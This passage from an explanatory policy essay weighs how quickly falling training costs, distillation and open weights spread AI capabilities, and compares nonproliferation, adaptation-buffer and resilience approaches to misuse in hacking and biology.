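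| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | 2.6 (from 1.2 to never) |
| Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | 9-fold | 3 to 40 | 2.1 (from 1.2 to 4.2) |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 2.0 (from 1.2 to 6.6) |
| MIRI | 20-fold | 2 to 200 | 1.5 (from 0.9 to 6.6) |

If chips also keep doubling in value for money every two years, the 4.2 years falls to 3.2 and the 2.6 years to about 2.2.

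Small developers may have to wait longer than these figures suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. Epoch AI reports that in small training runs of 10¹⁵ operations, the older design needed about 6 times as much computation for the same result. In runs 30 times as large, it needed 26 times as much. A developer with few chips therefore gains less from some improvements than a leader does. But the experiments were tiny by modern standards, so the pattern may not continue at the size of today's models.

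Limits on computation may also slow the search for better methods. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review which found that the largest past advances took a lot of computation to develop and test. American export controls might therefore make it harder for Chinese developers to discover such methods themselves. The controls would do less to stop them from using methods that American companies publish or fail to keep secret.

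### What a control adds to the delay

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how long a control delays a developer. If the control multiplies training costs by k, and costs fall by a factor of r each year, the developer has to wait an extra ln(k)/ln(r) years before it can afford the capability. The delay is therefore shorter when methods improve faster. If smuggled or inferior chips double the developer's costs, the extra delay is about seven and a half months if costs fall threefold a year, just under five months at sixfold, and less than three months at 20-fold. At these rates, a control that makes computation ten times as expensive delays the developer by between nine months and two years.

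Copying shortens the wait. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, a small early language model trained by distillation, kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities with about 3 percent of the training computation. If distillation saved a developer nine tenths of the cost in the example above, the wait would fall from 4.2 to 2.1 years at the threefold rate. At MIRI's faster rate, the wait would shrink by less than the formula gives, because MIRI's estimate already includes distilled models.

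If somebody publishes or steals the weights, other users do not have to train the model. Open-weight models have recently followed the best closed ones by several months, which is much less than most of the waits in the table. Well-funded companies develop these open-weight models, and they don't have to wait until training costs $1 million. A small group's access therefore depends much more on when such a company releases its weights than on when the group could afford to train a similar model.

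Chip controls can still have an effect after a model is released if the model needs many chips to run. Pilz and colleagues point out that computation limits how many copies of a model an actor can run at once, so a leader may still be able to run more copies than others whose models are equally good. This limit helps against simultaneous attacks on thousands of targets, but less against a single attack. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* cites a study in which language models produced working software exploits for about $24 each. It also cites an estimate that the price of a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of five to ten each year, so the limit weakens over time.

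### Nonproliferation, preparation or resilience

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued in 2025 that governments should keep the most dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors. They compare this with keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from them, an aim that even rival states can share. AI could make it far easier to attack a power grid or create a new disease, and a single successful attack might kill thousands or millions of people. They want governments to track advanced chips, companies to guard their models' weights, and developers to build models that refuse to help with attacks. They propose a separate strategy, deterrence, for competition between the great powers.

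Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), accepts most of this account of the danger but not the remedy. She distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier (the most advanced models at any given time) from policies aimed at a fixed capability. A government can track the frontier by watching a few enormous data centres. But the ability to help a beginner make smallpox is a fixed capability, so the computation it requires will keep falling. She asks readers to imagine that nuclear weapons needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to worry about the traces in ordinary soil.

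Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", and would use it to prepare. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, pay for vaccines that work against many viruses, and help power and water companies improve their security. She supports modest delays to lengthen the buffer, and tests that give earlier warning of what models will soon be able to do. Others have similar ideas. Pilz and colleagues write of a "critical period" before a dangerous capability spreads, and Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, aim to reduce the harm that a given capability does once it has spread.

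Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, put more weight on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* makes this argument, and their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) extends it. They object that nonproliferation relies on a single point of control, so one discovery that makes training much cheaper could defeat it and leave society unprepared. Better defences would help against attacks from any source, whether or not they involve AI.

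These positions overlap a good deal. Toner has found that many people who call for nonproliferation would be content with a delay of a year or two, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that limited restrictions can give defenders time. Screening DNA orders fits all three approaches. The remaining disagreements are about how much harm a widely held model could do, whether defenders can act in time, and the downsides of keeping restrictions in place.

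### How much harm could a widely held model do?

Nonproliferation makes most sense for a capability that favours attackers so strongly that no defence would be ready. Pilz and colleagues think such capabilities may exist in biology, since even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. They recommend that governments prepare ways to restrict such capabilities before they appear.

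Kapoor and Narayanan reply that a biological attack has many stages after the design, including obtaining materials, getting access to specialised equipment and acquiring tacit knowledge, and that governments can intervene at each stage. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which AI did not clearly help beginners, gives their argument limited support. But the trial was small, used older models and could not show what a trained biologist might do with a better model.

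The evidence that widely available models can help attackers is stronger for hacking than for biological weapons, because the open-weight model Kimi K3 has completed a whole simulated attack on an undefended network by itself. Hacking therefore looks like the more immediate problem, but biological weapons could kill far more people, so the case for lasting restrictions depends more on them. A government could reasonably restrict models that give substantial help with biological weapons while relying mainly on better defences to deal with hacking.

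### Can defenders use the time?

The value of a delay depends on what people do with it. Companies can repair a known software flaw in days or weeks, so even a few months may be very useful to them. Building vaccine factories or replacing old hospital equipment takes years, so a delay of a few months would make little difference to a government that had not already started.

Kapoor and Narayanan are fairly optimistic about software because of its history. For years, programs called fuzzers have found flaws far faster than people can, by feeding unusual inputs into software until it fails. Anyone could download them, but they became mainly tools for defence. Defenders had the advantage of knowing their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that such transitions can be rough, and that in the internet's early years teenagers brought down major shopping sites and search engines.

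In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview. When Kimi K3 came out in July, it was still well behind the best American models in the simulated attack, so the selected organisations seem to have had at least a three-month lead over attackers who relied on open weights. This is the sort of buffer Toner has in mind, and nonproliferation made it possible for a while, because it depended on Anthropic keeping the weights private.

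Large software companies have engineers who can check the flaws the model finds and repair them. A school or small hospital may have no security staff and would gain little from access to the model. It depends on its suppliers to make repairs and on somebody to install them. Kapoor and Narayanan call Project Glasswing important but, for this reason, insufficient. They want governments to pay for testing and repairs at schools, hospitals, power companies and small public agencies.

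Governments have done little of this so far. Kapoor and Narayanan call the American response underwhelming and blame a federal government that struggles to pass laws, fund programmes and coordinate its agencies. This is a serious weakness in both their proposal and Toner's, because improving the defences of thousands of institutions requires far more people to cooperate than restricting a few companies does. If governments cannot organise those improvements, a longer delay will help less, but having no delay would be even more dangerous.

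Toner also warns that her strategy could fail if several new threats arrive at once, or if somebody finds a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer for that capability. She does not apply the argument to the danger of advanced AI systems escaping human control, because people have much less experience of adapting to that.

### What does restriction cost?

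Restricting access also keeps useful tools from people who would never misuse them. Pilz and colleagues expect that when small groups and individuals can train capable models, they will find uses that large companies would not have pursued. The longer a restriction lasts, the more of these benefits people lose.

Controls on the spread of AI can also concentrate power. If a few companies control the strongest models, a government can more easily impose its wishes on them, and they can decide who else gets access. Kapoor and Narayanan worry that enforcement would lead to licences for new models, limits on open weights and perhaps controls on where researchers may travel. They cite the American government's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk in 2026 as an early sign. That designation put pressure on one company and did not stop anyone from downloading a model, so it is weak evidence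 about how a nonproliferation system would work. Their example of encryption is a closer comparison. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software because criminals could use it, but it later withdrew most of the restrictions, and the same technology came to protect online shopping and banking.

But free access might not spread power evenly. Fogelson and colleagues expect a few wealthy developers to keep the advantage in any field where extra ability is always valuable. Removing restrictions would give everyone else better models without removing that advantage.

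Controls become harder to enforce as training takes less computation. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 97,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 30 days at 40 percent of their maximum speed. If the computation needed for the same ability falls sixfold a year, about 75 chips would be enough for a 30-day run after four years. If it falls threefold a year, about 1,200 would be enough. Inspectors who began with a handful of giant data centres would then have to monitor many ordinary companies and universities, and anyone who already had the model's weights could skip the training run.
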